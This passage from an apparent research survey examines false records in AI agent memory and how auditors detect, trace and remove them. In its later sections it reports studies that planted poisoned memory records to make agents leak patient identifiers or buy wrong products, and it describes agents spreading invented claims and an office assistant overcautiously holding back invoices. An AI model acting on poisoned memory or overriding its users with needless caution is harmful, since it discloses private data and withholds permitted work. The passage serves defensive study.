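Adding the second model raised the AUC for stable errors from 0.69–0.79 to 0.79–0.88 on datasets that the probes weren't trained on. The AUC rose in all eight combinations of model and dataset, by 0.05 to 0.10.

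The second model's size seems to have mattered more than its family. When Qwen2.5 7B answered SciQ questions, its own probe had an AUC of 0.825. Adding a small model raised this to 0.836 with Qwen and 0.845 with Llama, while adding a large one raised it to 0.869 with Qwen and 0.879 with Llama. With the large Qwen model, the best weight was *λ* = 1, which gives the original model's probe no weight, so much of the gain may come from having a more capable model read the answer.

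The method requires labelled errors for training and access to hidden states, which providers of commercial models generally don't offer. An auditor without that access could give a different model the transcript, but not the existing records, and compare the records it writes with the existing ones. This check is simpler than the one Tan and colleagues tested, so their AUCs don't measure how well it would work.

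### Adding noise to the question

Another approach is to look for signs that a model's confidence in an answer is fragile. Liew, Tan and Abdul Majeed (2026), in *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations*, call recurring confident errors "stubborn hallucinations". They hypothesise that a model learns most true facts from many different contexts, so small disturbances barely affect them. A stubborn error may instead come from a few memorised examples, so a small disturbance should affect it more.

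Their method uses gradients. A gradient is the list of adjustments to a model's internal settings that would most quickly make a given answer more likely. The method works in four steps:

1. The model answers the question, and a separate program picks out the key name or other entity in the answer.
2. The method computes the gradient for that entity, *g*.
3. It adds a little random noise to the numbers that represent the question and computes the gradient again, *g*′.
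4. It combines the size of the first gradient with the change in direction between the two.

The score is

*S* = ‖*g*‖ × (1 − cos(*g*, *g*′))

The first factor is the length of the original gradient. The cosine is 1 if the two gradients point in the same direction and lower otherwise, so a high score suggests an error.

Liew and colleagues tested this on repeated errors by sampling five answers per question from Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B and keeping only the questions on which the answers agreed. The method's AUC was 0.70 to 0.78 across three datasets, the highest of the seven detectors in every case. Its lead over the next best ranged from about 0.12 to less than 0.01, so on some datasets a simpler method did almost as well.

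The theory behind the score is incomplete. The main proof assumes that the original gradient is zero, but then the score would be zero for both true and false answers. Measurements of how sharply the model's loss (how poorly it predicts the answer) curves around each answer support the theory more directly. The curvature was on average 2.5 times greater for stubborn errors than for facts, and it correlated strongly with the score. According to the paper, the amount of noise barely matters, but in one combination the AUC ranged from 0.69 to 0.80 depending on the noise level.

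The larger problem for a memory audit is that the method concerns facts a model learned in training. The invoice limit was in a transcript, so the model is unlikely to have memorised it. Liew and colleagues also warn that the method may flag rare true facts, because models tend to memorise those too. The method needs access to gradients, which rules out closed commercial models, and it checks one entity at a time instead of a whole rule. The results are promising evidence that some stable errors leave a trace inside a model, but nobody seems to have tested the method on memory records.

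### Errors that different models share

A second model helps only as far as its mistakes differ from the first model's. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on one collection of results and 60% on another, about double the baseline or higher. Models from the same developer agreed more often, as did pairs of accurate models. Replacing a weak checker with a strong one may therefore bring more shared errors.

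Zhang and colleagues found a large overlap in the test items that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 consistently got wrong. Of the 4,264 items that both models answered, both were consistently wrong on 159, while independent errors would have produced about 45 such items. If each model's rate of consistent errors on these items was close to its overall rate of about 5%, the two models shared more than half of their consistent errors.

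That is far above Tan and colleagues' 9.6%, but Zhang and colleagues used newer models, mostly multiple-choice questions and a looser definition of consistency. Multiple choice limits the number of wrong answers, so some agreement is inevitable. A false record can take many more forms, so two models that independently write "500" would be stronger evidence than two that both choose option C.

Adding more models doesn't solve the problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, then compared their verdicts with the majority view of 100 people. Kohli estimated how many independent votes the panel was worth:

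*n*ₑ = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *φ*)

Here *k* is the number of models and *φ* is the average correlation between their errors. With nine models and a correlation of 0.39, *n*ₑ is about 2.2. If the average correlation stays the same, adding models can't raise *n*ₑ above 1/*φ*, or about 2.6. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) derives a similar limit for judges whose errors are equally correlated.

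When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of similar accuracy would almost never all be wrong. Some of the "errors" may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, but agreement is also unreliable on questions with clear answers. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, so an auditor who followed the majority would have discarded many correct answers.

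An auditor can try to choose models whose errors overlap less, but models from different companies may still make the same errors. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) compared the open-ended writing of 38 models by compressing it. If two models' texts take up much less space when compressed together than separately, the texts share patterns. After adjusting for how often each character code appears, they found that models with less similar patterns shared fewer wrong answers on unrelated tests.

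The average overlap in errors fell from 0.167 for the most similar pairs of models to 0.086 for the least similar, on a scale where 0 is the overlap expected by chance and 1 is the maximum. This could help an auditor pick a second model, though even the least similar pairs shared more errors than chance would predict.

Models can also produce the same false record because they were given the same faulty source. If speech-recognition software turned "5,000" into "500" in the transcript, every model that copied the figure accurately would record the wrong limit. Adding more models would not reveal the error without the original audio or the company's rules.

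### Errors that spread through a group of agents

Seven agents in the same system might each save the same invoice limit. Those records look like seven independent reports, but the agents may have persuaded one another. Xu, An and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Agents "Misremember" Collectively* with ManBench, a set of 4,838 multiple-choice questions. An agent first answered each question alone, then read a discussion in which other agents argued, as instructed, for a particular wrong answer.

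The agent answered again, either immediately or with only a summary of the discussion's conclusions, which stood in for long-term memory. The researchers measured how many of its originally correct answers became wrong. The results below are for groups whose members had no special roles.

| Model | Correct answers lost immediately | Correct answers lost after the summary |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 27% | 3% |
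| Claude 4 Sonnet | 15% | 11% |
| GPT-4o | 46% | 37% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 53% | 49% |
| Qwen3 235B | 67% | 48% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62% | 85% |

GPT-5 often adopted the group's error during the discussion but recovered almost completely when it saw only the summary. Llama 3.1 8B did worse with the summary, perhaps because the summary gave the group's conclusion without the argument behind it. Whether turning a discussion into a memory preserves or removes a shared error therefore depends on the model, so an auditor can't assume either outcome.

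Larger groups were more persuasive up to a point. With GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, the share of correct answers that were immediately lost rose from about 37% with one other agent to about 56% with seven, then levelled off. When the other agents played roles, such as an expert or a doubter who is later persuaded, their influence peaked at six agents and then fell. Xu and colleagues suggest that a large, coordinated group made the agent suspicious, but they didn't test that explanation directly.

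The experiment shows how easily agreement can spread once several agents push for a false answer, but not how often agents do this without being instructed to. Several of the models tested are also well behind current ones. Still, the contact list in the AI Village suggests that agents can spread an invented claim without anyone telling them to.

Instructions can help an agent keep its correct answers. When Xu and colleagues told GPT-4o to settle on its own answer before considering the group's, the share of correct answers it immediately abandoned fell from 46% to 18%. Training an agent to resist the group can also cause errors. A version of Llama 3.1 8B trained only to resist false claims lost 38.5% of its correct answers even when the other agents were right. Adding examples in which the group gave good advice reduced that loss to 1.1%, and the model kept most of its resistance to false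 claims.

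## Checking records against the history they came from

Asking more models about the invoice limit only helps if at least one of them gives a different answer. A source check compares the record with the interaction history or an outside authority, so it can catch a mistake that every model would make. For example, if the transcript shows that the user said 5,000, a record of 500 is wrong.

The fullest evidence on checking memory records against their sources comes from DerivAudit, a method Liu and Zhao present in *Memory Is a Derivation*. It tests whether the history available when a record was written supports everything in the record.

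### How the check works

An auditor would take these steps:

1. Fetch the passages that the record cites.
2. Search the rest of the history, up to the moment of the write, for other relevant passages. DerivAudit uses a keyword search that adds up to 12 passages, with a limit of 16 in total.
3. Split the record into everything it asserts, including the links between facts, the timing and the degree of certainty.
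4. Test each assertion against all the passages together.
5. Pass the record only if the passages support every assertion.

Step 5 can be written as

*Y*(*m*, *E*) = 1 if *E* supports every *o* in *O*(*m*), and 0 otherwise

Here *m* is the record, *E* is the set of passages and *O*(*m*) is the list of assertions. The record "The user moved to Boston because of the new job" contains three assertions, which are that the user moved, that there is a new job, and that the job was the reason for the move. A transcript could easily support the first two without the third.

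DerivAudit checks separately whether the passages imply each assertion and whether they imply its opposite, so it doesn't count a lack of evidence as a contradiction. It doesn't count a later change as a contradiction either, so a record that has since gone out of date isn't a bad write.

The search in step 2 leaves out later sessions, and DerivAudit doesn't count earlier records as independent evidence. Both rules matter for recurring false records. If a checker could use the office assistant's first record as evidence, it would pass the second, and the seven records would then support one another. Later sessions could also mislead the checker about the first record, because by then the agent has written to Dana about the false limit.

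Even with these rules, a checker could accept the agent's own message to Dana as support for the later summaries. The auditor should therefore ignore what the agent said about things only the user or the company could know.

Leaving out later sessions makes sense when the auditor is checking whether the agent was justified in writing a record. The auditor needs those sessions to check whether the record is still true, because the user may have corrected it since.

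### Results from 400 records

Liu and Zhao audited 400 records, half from LoCoMo conversations and half from HaluMem. The conversations come from benchmarks, but the records are unedited model output with no planted errors.

| Result | LoCoMo | HaluMem |
|---|---|---|
| Records without enough support in their citations | 42.5% | 51.0% |
| Share of those that the wider history supported | 60.0% | 59.8% |
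| All records supported by citations alone | 53.5% | 47.0% |
| All records supported after the wider search | 79.5% | 77.0% |

Deleting every record with inadequate citations would have removed more good records than bad ones. But 17–21% of all records still lacked support after the wider search, so poor citations were only part of the problem.

Of the 201 records that their citations supported, 39 could be confirmed only by reading several passages together. A checker that looks at one passage at a time could reject all 39.

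Two model instances labelled each record independently, and a third settled their disagreements. Human reviewers agreed with 96% of the labels in a sample. If the search reached its limit without finding support, the researchers treated the record as unresolved, because the evidence might have been in a passage they didn't retrieve. Of the 400 records, 391 had a clear label; 313 were supported and 78 were unsupported or contradicted.

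### True parts in a false record

In one HaluMem conversation, Sharon Brown aspires to establish a sports academy. The history also mentions, separately, that she has a supportive social network. The model recorded that she is actively building the academy and that her network supports this effort. This overstates her progress and wrongly ties her network's general support to the academy. A check of names and topics would miss both errors because all the names and topics come from the history.

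A wider search can also expose a false record that its citations seem to support. According to one LoCoMo record, Tim has been learning the violin for about four months. Tim did say he was learning the violin, but the four months referred to the piano. The checker passed the record when given only the cited passages and rejected it when given more of the history.

Splitting a record into separate facts can make an unsupported link between them harder to find. Liu and Zhao tested several ways of checking on 512 constructed records, using Qwen3-30B-A3B and Gemma-4-31B. Qwen detected 60.8% of the unsupported links when it judged each record as a whole, but only 16.5% when it checked just the individual facts. Gemma's rate fell from 93.7% to zero. The individual facts were often true, and the list of facts to check didn't include the false link between them.

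Listing the links along with the facts worked fairly well for Qwen, which detected 59.5% of the unsupported links and kept 94.9% of the valid records that needed several passages. With the same format, Gemma rejected all 39 of those valid records, so an auditor can't assume a checking format that works with one model will work with another.

False links are especially hard to detect when the related facts are scattered through the history. In a test built from 70 matched sets of examples, Qwen caught only 8.6% of these invalid records when it judged each record as a whole, and 11.4% when it also had a list of the record's assertions.

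When the researchers replaced the related facts with irrelevant text of the same length, Qwen's acceptance of the invalid records fell from 88% to 10% with the first method and to zero with the second. The related facts apparently made the false link look plausible, and the length of the history doesn't seem to be the main reason Qwen accepted the records. Liu and Zhao call this effect of related facts the "distributed-evidence paradox", because valid records often depend on scattered facts too.

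### How many bad records get through

A memory system can run a source check before it saves a record. To test this, Liu and Zhao had three models decide which of the 391 labelled records to admit. In the table, "rescued" records are good ones whose support lies outside their own citations.

| Model | Material for the check | Unsupported records admitted | Supported records kept | Rescued records kept |
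|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | Citations only | 84.6% | 90.4% | 82.1% |
| Qwen3-30B | Wider history | 80.8% | 90.1% | 93.8% |
| Qwen3-30B | Wider history and list of assertions | 76.9% | 90.7% | 92.9% |
| Gemma-4-31B | Citations only | 66.7% | 83.7% | 58.0% |
| Gemma-4-31B | Wider history | 76.9% | 97.1% | 95.5% |
| Gemma-4-31B | Wider history and list of assertions | 59.0% | 93.9% | 92.0% |
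| Llama-3.3-70B | Citations only | 83.3% | 94.6% | 85.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Wider history | 89.7% | 97.4% | 98.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Wider history and list of assertions | 88.5% | 97.4% | 97.3% |

The wider history clearly helped the models keep good records, but they still accepted between 59% and 90% of the bad ones. With no check, about 20% of the saved records would have been unsupported. With the wider history and the list of assertions, the share would have been 14% for Gemma, 17% for Qwen and 18% for Llama, which is a small improvement for the extra work.

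Gemma and Llama accepted more bad records when given the wider history than when given only the citations. The related passages may have made false combinations look plausible, as in the experiment with scattered facts.

The table isn't a fair ranking of the models because the researchers used other conversations to choose a cutoff for Qwen's scores, but took Gemma's and Llama's yes-or-no verdicts as they were. Without that cutoff, Qwen admitted 96–99% of the unsupported records. The study also didn't test the strongest current models, which may do better.

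Adding more checks can cause the opposite problem, making models admit fewer supported records. Liu and Zhao left supported records unchanged but asked the models to verify two or four additional true statements. With four extra statements, Gemma's admission rate fell from 93.3% to 2.6%, and Llama's fell from 97.4% to 35.5%. Qwen's barely changed, from 99.4% to 98.1%.

Ordinary mistakes on individual statements are unlikely to explain Gemma's result. If each extra statement had an independent 95% chance of passing, adding four would have lowered the pass rate only from 93.3% to about 76%. The longer list seems to have made Gemma much less likely to approve anything. Before relying on a checker, an auditor should test it on records known to be good, and repeat the test whenever the number of checks changes.

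Rejecting a good record can do as much harm as admitting a bad one. In a further experiment, the researchers gave a model a correct record, a distorted one or none. The failure rate was 84 to 93 percentage points higher with the distorted record than with the correct one, and 93 to 99.5 points higher with no record. These effects are so large partly because the researchers chose questions that depended on the record.

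### Drift over repeated rewriting

A record that passes a source check when the model first writes it can become false during consolidation. Liu and Zhao followed records through repeated rewriting and measured two kinds of drift: changes in an event's recorded time, and changes in its status, such as a plan being recorded as something that had already happened.

| Model and type of drift | After the first write | After four rounds of rewriting |
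|---|---|---|
| Gemma, timing | 8.4% | 69.7% |
| Gemma, status | 15.8% | 78.1% |
| Qwen, timing | 7.0% | 91.1% |
| Qwen, status | 12.0% | 92.6% |

The mix of records, their citations and the writing model's settings also changed between rounds, so rewriting may not account for the whole increase. The final rates are still high enough that an auditor shouldn't rely on a check made when a record was first written.

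Each rewritten record needs checking against the original conversation, because a comparison with the previous version can miss gradual drift. "Hopes to open an academy" might become "is planning an academy", then "is setting up an academy", then "runs an academy". Each change looks small, but the last record is false.

### Why the source has to survive

An auditor can't check a record against a conversation that the user has deleted. Kwon (2026) used simple arithmetic in *Reclaim Evaluation* to show that losing the source also makes errors harder to correct.

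In one of Kwon's problems, a customer buys 7 notebooks at $4 each and 9 pens at $2 each. A planted note lists the pens subtotal as $27, so the model gets a total of $55 instead of $46. A new session then starts with only a short memory note from the first. The user says that the pens subtotal is wrong and asks the model to check it, without giving the right figure.

| Contents of the memory note | Llama 3.1 8B recovers the right total | Grok 4.3 recovers the right total |
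|---|---|---|
| The wrong total | 0% | 0% |
| The wrong total and irrelevant text | 0% | 0% |
| The purchases, without the total | 99% | 100% |

The zeros follow from the design, as Kwon acknowledges, because nobody can recalculate a total without the prices and quantities. The models' behaviour without the source is more informative. Both always declined to answer when the note was empty, but when it contained the wrong total, Llama gave a wrong answer 17% of the time and Grok 57%.

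Four of the eight models Kwon tested were more likely to give a wrong answer with the false note than with an empty one. The other four, all from OpenAI or Anthropic, declined to answer in both cases. But when the answer form required a number and offered no way to decline, those four returned the wrong total from the note 72–100% of the time. They never gave that number when the note was empty. Many agent tools have required fields like this. If an auditor knows a record is wrong but can't recover the right value, deleting it is probably safer than keeping it.

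An error can also spread to new records when the source is lost. Kwon had models keep a running total over eight purchases, passing only a short memory from one step to the next, and planted an error in the first subtotal. When the memory kept the total but not the purchases, an average of 7.3 of the 8 totals were wrong for Llama and 7.0 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Without the planted error, none were wrong.

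Keeping the purchases in memory prevented this only while they fit within the 200-character limit. By the eighth step they no longer fit, and neither model could recover the right total.

A strong model may treat an incomplete list as complete. In 96 tests with incomplete lists, Claude Opus 4.8 added up the remaining items and gave the result as the full total every time. Adding a line with the number of original items left led Claude to mention the gap or decline in 94 of the 96 tests, but led Llama to do so in only 6.

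A check at write time worked better because it didn't depend on the model that read the note. A program recalculated the answer from the shortened note and compared it with the answer from the full source. It caught all 456 incomplete notes. This works only for answers that a program can calculate, and it can't detect errors already in the full source.

Commercial and open-source memory tools don't always keep the details needed to correct a record. When Llama wrote the memories and answered the questions, it recovered the right total 38% of the time with a running summary from LangChain, a popular toolkit, and 9% of the time with mem0. When Sonnet wrote the LangChain summary, the rate rose to 88% because Sonnet kept the purchases in it. Using a stronger model to write the memories didn't fix mem0, because the purchases were hard to find among figures that mem0 had added.

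The same idea applies to the invoice limit, although it, like most records, is not a sum. If the store keeps the user's sentence next to the record, a later model can see that 500 should be 5,000. If the store keeps only "Invoices over 500 need Dana's approval", a model told that the limit is wrong can only ask what it should be.

### What four memory systems keep and check

Some newer memory systems keep the source or run a check when they write a record. *MemTxn* (Cui, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a strict rule that requires every content word in the new value to appear in the cited passage, in the same order. In a test on 12 source items, the rule accepted all 60 supported records and rejected all 179 bad ones.

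The researchers made the bad records by inserting a negation, reordering words or substituting words from elsewhere. They made none by leaving words out, and the rule allows omissions. It could therefore accept "invoices over 5,000 need Dana's sign-off" as a record of "I think invoices over 5,000 need Dana's sign-off", losing the user's doubt. It might also accept the false record about Tim's violin if one cited passage contained both of his remarks. The rule would catch 500 in place of 5,000, but a perfect score on three kinds of artificial error is little evidence of how it would handle ordinary model output.

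*Eywa* (Joshi, 2026) keeps the user's messages unchanged and links each extracted fact to its source. Before saving a fact, the system looks for wording that overlaps with the source, checks that exact values such as dates and amounts appear there, and tests whether the subject, negation and uncertainty match. In an audit of 132 proposed facts, it rejected 11. Joshi doesn't report how many of the 11 were false, or how many false facts passed. About two-thirds of the proposed facts contained no exact value, so most decisions depend on the looser tests.

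A third system, MemIR, stores original passages, search cues and claims as separate types of entry. Only claims count as facts, and every claim must point to at least one passage. *Mitigating Provenance-Role Collapse in Long-Term Agents via Typed Memory Representation* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports an average score of 48.26 on a benchmark of long conversations, compared with 40.68 for the next best system. The benchmark measures the quality of answers, not the truth of records. A claim can also point to a passage that doesn't support it, and in DerivAudit's sample the citations were inadequate for almost half the records.

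Yang, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *TRUSTMEM*, use a checker during training instead. A language model scores each memory update on whether it keeps the important new information, preserves valid old records and adds only supported content. The model being trained learns to prefer higher-scoring updates. When GPT-4o-mini judged the trained model's updates, 8.08% left out important information, 0.14% distorted something and 0.01% added unsupported content.

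The last figure looks excellent, but the checker accepts the previous contents of the memory store as support. If the store already contains an invoice limit of 500, an update that repeats it counts as faithful even if the limit is wrong. The system may therefore add few new inventions but keep old ones, which is the main danger with recurring false records. On HaluMem, which compares records with the dialogue, the system's records scored only 67.8% for accuracy. The two tests use different data and definitions, so the gap doesn't measure this weakness directly.

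Keeping original conversations also reduces users' privacy, since the conversations may contain far more personal information than the records do. Joshi's design therefore lets users delete the source messages, but this also removes the evidence an auditor would need.

### Accurate records of false statements

A record that matches the history perfectly can still be wrong if the user made a mistake or something changed later. Joshi says that a link to the source shows support but not "external truth", and Cui and colleagues don't claim that their system guarantees that a source is true.

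A record can match the conversation it came from and still be false. In one of their tests, the memory store first lists the French film director Cédric Klapisch as a citizen of France, and a later entry lists him as a citizen of Malaysia. Their system always uses the latest statement, so it answers "Malaysia". The benchmark marks this as correct because it tests whether a system applies updates, including some that are deliberately untrue. In a real memory store, the same rule would replace a true record with a false one, and the change would pass a check against the conversation.

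The right source for checking a record depends on the claim. Users can usually settle questions about their own preferences and plans, so the conversation is often enough for those. They are less reliable on company rules, other people's permissions, prices or medical facts. For the invoice limit, the auditor should ask Dana or consult the written policy. For Alice's clearance, the right source was the staff directory, and adding it prevented the wrong decisions in Kwon's access test. Outside sources can be outdated too, so the auditor should record which source they used and when.

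Looking up every record would take too long, but a memory system can avoid presenting an unverified remark as a fact. For example, the transcript can fully confirm the record "On 3 May, the user said they thought invoices over 5,000 needed Dana's sign-off", whatever the company's real limit is. But models often ignore such attributions, so the agent still needs to check the company's policy before an action where a mistake would have serious consequences.

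## Finding and removing the record behind a repeated failure

Suppose the office assistant keeps holding back invoices that nobody needs to approve. Its memory may contain a false record of the approval limit. Or the record may be correct, but the agent fails to find it or misreads it. The model may also be overcautious about payments whatever its memory contains. Deleting a record helps only in the first case, so the auditor has to find the cause before repairing anything.

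### Bad records and badly used ones

In *MemTrace*, Long, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to separate missing evidence from badly used evidence. They tested 13 memory systems on 835 facts, mostly about users, from HaluMem's conversations, and asked about each fact in several ways. Accuracy depended heavily on how they asked. Near the end of the conversations, the retrieval system HippoRAG-v2 correctly answered 45% of questions about a fact's current state and 51% about an earlier state, but only 13% about how the fact had changed. A wrong answer about a change is therefore weak evidence that the underlying records are false.

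For 300 questions, the researchers checked whether a simple search could find the session that contained the evidence. It missed the session for only 21. A system built on the same search answered 59 of the other 279 questions correctly and failed on 220, so failures where the search could find the session were about ten times as common as cases where it missed the session. When the researchers put the evidence directly into the model's input, the model answered 80–84% of the failed questions correctly, depending on which system had failed.

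The memory store could still be at fault, because the search looked for the original session rather than the system's record of it. If the system had recorded 500 instead of 5,000, the evidence would still count as retrievable. The ratio also depends on a single search method, as Long and colleagues acknowledge.

*MemDoctor* traced 394 of one system's 467 failures to a particular step by replacing the output of one step at a time with a correct version and checking whether the final answer became right. Retrieval caused 34% of the traced failures, writing to memory 18%, later updates 10% and generating the answer 38%. Repairing a record would have been the wrong response to most of them, although these percentages come from one small model and conversations that include images.

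An auditor can test a single failure in a similar way. If the agent still holds back the invoice for 700 when its input contains the correct limit and no false record, the problem is probably in the model or its instructions.

### What logs cannot settle

Reading the logs takes fewer resources than rerunning the agent, but it can lead to the wrong cause. Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Misattribution Gap*. They planted records that looked like ordinary company policy in a memory store shared by three report-writing agents. The records led the agents to include customer or patient identifiers that the real rules forbid. The team then used three existing log-analysis methods to look for the cause of the failure in 64 of these cases.

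One method attributed all 64 failures to the model, and the paper's abstract presents this as the main result. But a second method attributed 32 failures to memory and 32 to the model, and the third labelled all 64 ambiguous. A company that trusted the first method would retrain the model and leave the bad record in place, so the failure would return.

Ahad and colleagues also argue that nobody can avoid this mistake by examining the model alone, because any series of logs from an agent with a bad record could have come from an agent with a clean memory and a badly trained model.

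The argument is sound for an auditor who looks only at behaviour, but it doesn't cover one who reads the retrieved records and compares them with the company's real policy. The proof includes the retrieved text in the log but treats a planted record and harmless filler as indistinguishable because safety filters pass both, although a person could tell them apart. In 59 of 65 cases, the agent's written reasoning cited the planted record as its authority, which would have helped an auditor find it.

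Zou, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *From Attack Success to Attack Severity*, give a more general limit on finding a cause by observation alone. Suppose that one of two records caused a failure and that both are equally likely. Let *ε* be the total variation distance between what the auditor would observe in the two cases. It is 0 if the observations would follow exactly the same pattern and 1 if they could never overlap. The probability of choosing the wrong record is then at least

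(1 − *ε*)/2

If *ε* is 0, the auditor can do no better than toss a coin. If it is 0.2, even a perfect analysis of the observations will be wrong at least 40% of the time.

An agent's memory might contain one record that invoices over 500 need Dana's approval and another that Dana checks every invoice from a new supplier. If the agent holds back an invoice for 700 from a new supplier, either record could explain it. More logs will help only if they include a case that only one of the records covers, such as an invoice for 700 from an existing supplier. Otherwise the auditor has to create such a case, or change the memory and run the task again.

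### Removing one record at a time

A removal test reruns a task without a given record, or with the record altered, to see whether it caused the behaviour. An auditor would take these steps:

1. Copy the memory store and set up a test environment in which the agent can't send real messages or payments.
2. Run the failing task several times with the full store. Stop if the failure doesn't come back.
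3. List the candidate records, starting with those the agent retrieves most often.
4. Remove one record, repeat the search, and run the task the same number of times.
5. If the failure stops, mark the record as a suspect. Otherwise, put it back and try the next one.

The effect of a record *m* in a store *M* is

effect(*m*) = *F*(*M*) − *F*(*M* without *m*)

Here *F* is the share of runs that fail. If the agent holds back the invoice in nine of ten runs with the record and one of ten without it, the effect is 0.8. Erasing the whole memory, as Dixit and colleagues did, can show that memory matters but not which record causes the failure.

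Ahad and colleagues used a version of this test that takes a majority vote over repeated runs and stops at the first removal that ends the failure. It found the planted record in 21 of 25 scenarios and raised no false alarms in 14 scenarios without one. A tool that judged records by their content found none of the 25 planted records.

The paper's headline figure of 87.5% is 21 out of 24, which excludes a scenario in which the failure didn't recur. In the three misses, the model kept disclosing patient identifiers after the planted record was gone. The researchers think it picked them up from clinical terms in the agents' earlier outputs, which were also in the memory store.

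These results are probably optimistic. They come from the sixth version of the experiment, after the team had changed the number of repeats and replaced a troublesome test record. The earlier versions found 76–84% of the planted records, and two of them raised one false alarm each. The 25 scenarios also reuse only eight planted records. Zero false alarms in 14 scenarios is weak evidence of a low false-alarm rate, since a method with a true rate of 19% would raise none about 5% of the time.

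An answer that goes wrong by chance can seem to be caused by a false record. *MemDoctor* planted errors in memory and found 267 answers that became wrong. It then restored the original facts, repeated the questions, and compared the results with a control in which only the order of the sentences had changed. Restoring the facts corrected 209 of the answers, but 55 of the 267 were chance changes or also went wrong in the control, so about a fifth of the apparent effects were unrelated to the planted errors. An auditor can use the same control by making a harmless edit to the suspect record and checking that the failure continues.

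Intermittent failures make the responsible record harder to find. If a failure occurs in 60% of runs, five runs in a row will avoid it by chance about 1% of the time (0.4⁵). Testing 1,000 irrelevant records with five runs each would therefore produce about ten false suspects, so the auditor should test every suspect again with new runs.

**The number of runs grows with the number of records tested.** Testing *n* records with *r* runs each takes (*n* + 1) × *r* runs, including *r* initial runs with the full store. With five runs each, testing 1,000 records takes 5,005 runs, while testing only the five records that the agent retrieved for the failing task takes 30.

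The work grows much faster if the auditor has to remove records in combination, because the number of possible combinations doubles with each additional record. Ahad and colleagues note that the work their method requires could grow exponentially in this way in the worst case.

### When seven copies support the same mistake

The false invoice limit of 500 appears in seven records. Suppose the search returns five records at a time, all containing the limit. If the auditor deletes one of them, the search returns a sixth copy in its place. The agent still reads the limit five times and holds back the invoice.

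Deleting any one of the seven copies of the record has no effect, even though together they cause the failure. Deleting all five retrieved copies doesn't help either, because the search then finds the other two. An auditor who tested only single records would wrongly conclude that memory wasn't the cause.

In *MemDoctor*, a planted false value raised the rate of wrong answers by 68 percentage points when nothing else in memory could answer the question, but by only 10 points when other records or images could. The extra copies of the correct information hid much of the false record's effect. Extra copies of a false record can likewise keep causing an error after one copy is removed.

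The simplest remedy is to group records that contain the same claim and remove the whole group at once. For the invoice limit, the auditor could group every record that mentions Dana and an amount of 500, plus any record whose provenance leads back to one of these. Testing the group takes no more runs than testing a single record. But if the auditor overlooks a copy worded "Dana signs off on anything above five hundred", the failure will continue and the group will seem not to have caused it.

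The auditor can also reverse the test by removing all the suspect records, checking that the failure stops, and then putting them back one at a time. Any one of the seven copies would bring the failure back, so this test identifies all seven. Removing a record tests whether it is necessary for the failure, while adding it back tests whether it is sufficient. The reverse test would miss a failure that needs two records together, so neither test can replace the other.

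### Combining removal with a search for oddities

*MemAudit* (Tan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for finding the records behind harmful behaviour after someone has noticed it. Another 2026 paper of the same name, by Ma and colleagues, reconstructs users' characteristics from a memory store.

The method gives every record two scores. The first comes from a removal test, summed over all the observed failures. The second measures how much a record contradicts other records on similar subjects, with closer matches counting for more. After rescaling both, the method combines them:

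score = *α* × removal + (1 − *α*) × contradiction

It tests all the records before deleting those with the highest combined scores, so an early deletion can't affect later tests. The researchers set *α* to 0.6.

They planted records that made agents answer certain questions wrongly or buy the wrong product in a simulated shop. They then compared the method with three simpler ways of choosing the same number of records to delete. The table shows the share of test cases in which the planted records still caused a wrong answer or purchase.

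| Task and model | Before deletion | Random records | Most-retrieved records | Records that contradict their neighbours | *MemAudit* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, GPT-4o | 70% | 74% | 67% | 58% | 0% |
| Questions, GPT-4o-mini | 50% | 49% | 52% | 58% | 0% |
| Questions, DeepSeek | 70% | 70% | 73% | 77% | 10% |
| Shopping, GPT-4o | 83% | 87% | 69% | 78% | 0% |
| Shopping, GPT-4o-mini | 80% | 82% | 77% | 68% | 0% |
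| Shopping, DeepSeek | 80% | 78% | 66% | 79% | 0% |

Both scores seem to matter. With the removal score alone, 28–48% of the cases still failed, and with the contradiction score alone, 32–50% did.

The method is sensitive to *α*, however. Failure rates were 24–36% at 0.4 and 19–40% at 0.8, and fell to nearly zero only at 0.6. This comparison used the same tasks as the main results, so the setting may suit those tasks better than others. The researchers also retested the agents on the tasks they had used to find the bad records, which doesn't show how well the repair works on new tasks.

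The method broke down when bad records made up about a quarter of the store. On the questions, it eliminated the failures when 10% of the records were bad. At 25%, between 40% and 70% of the cases still failed, and at 50%, at least 90% did. In the shopping task, the failure rate rose from zero when 15% of the records were bad to 80–87% when 24% were. The results at 20% are less clear, because DeepSeek's failure rate on the questions is 10% in one table and 0% in another.

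Tan, Yao and colleagues explain the breakdown the same way as the problem of the seven copies. Removing one bad record changes little when others support the same behaviour, and records that agree with one another no longer look odd. For a store this corrupted, they suggest restoring an earlier version or cleaning the whole store.

The share of bad records in the whole store may not be the best warning sign. Seven false records out of 1,000 are only 0.7%, but they could fill all five results returned by a search about invoices.

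### Letting the agent diagnose itself

Running many removal tests takes a lot of compute, so it would help if the agent could find its own bad records. In *MemDoctor*, the model that built the memory works backwards from its answer. It lists the facts the question needs and looks for them in the retrieved records, then in lower-ranked records, and then in earlier versions of the records. If a fact is missing or wrong in all of these, the system attributes the failure to the step that wrote the record, and rewrites the record from the original conversation. It accepts a diagnosis only if it can locate the cited evidence in memory.

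The researchers tested this on 247 wrong answers caused by planted errors. The system identified the faulty step in 67% of cases and recovered the correct answer in 62%.

| Planted error | Faulty step identified | Correct answer recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Search misses the record | 71% | 69% |
| Record leaves out the fact | 68% | 30% |
| Record gives a false value | 57% | 67% |

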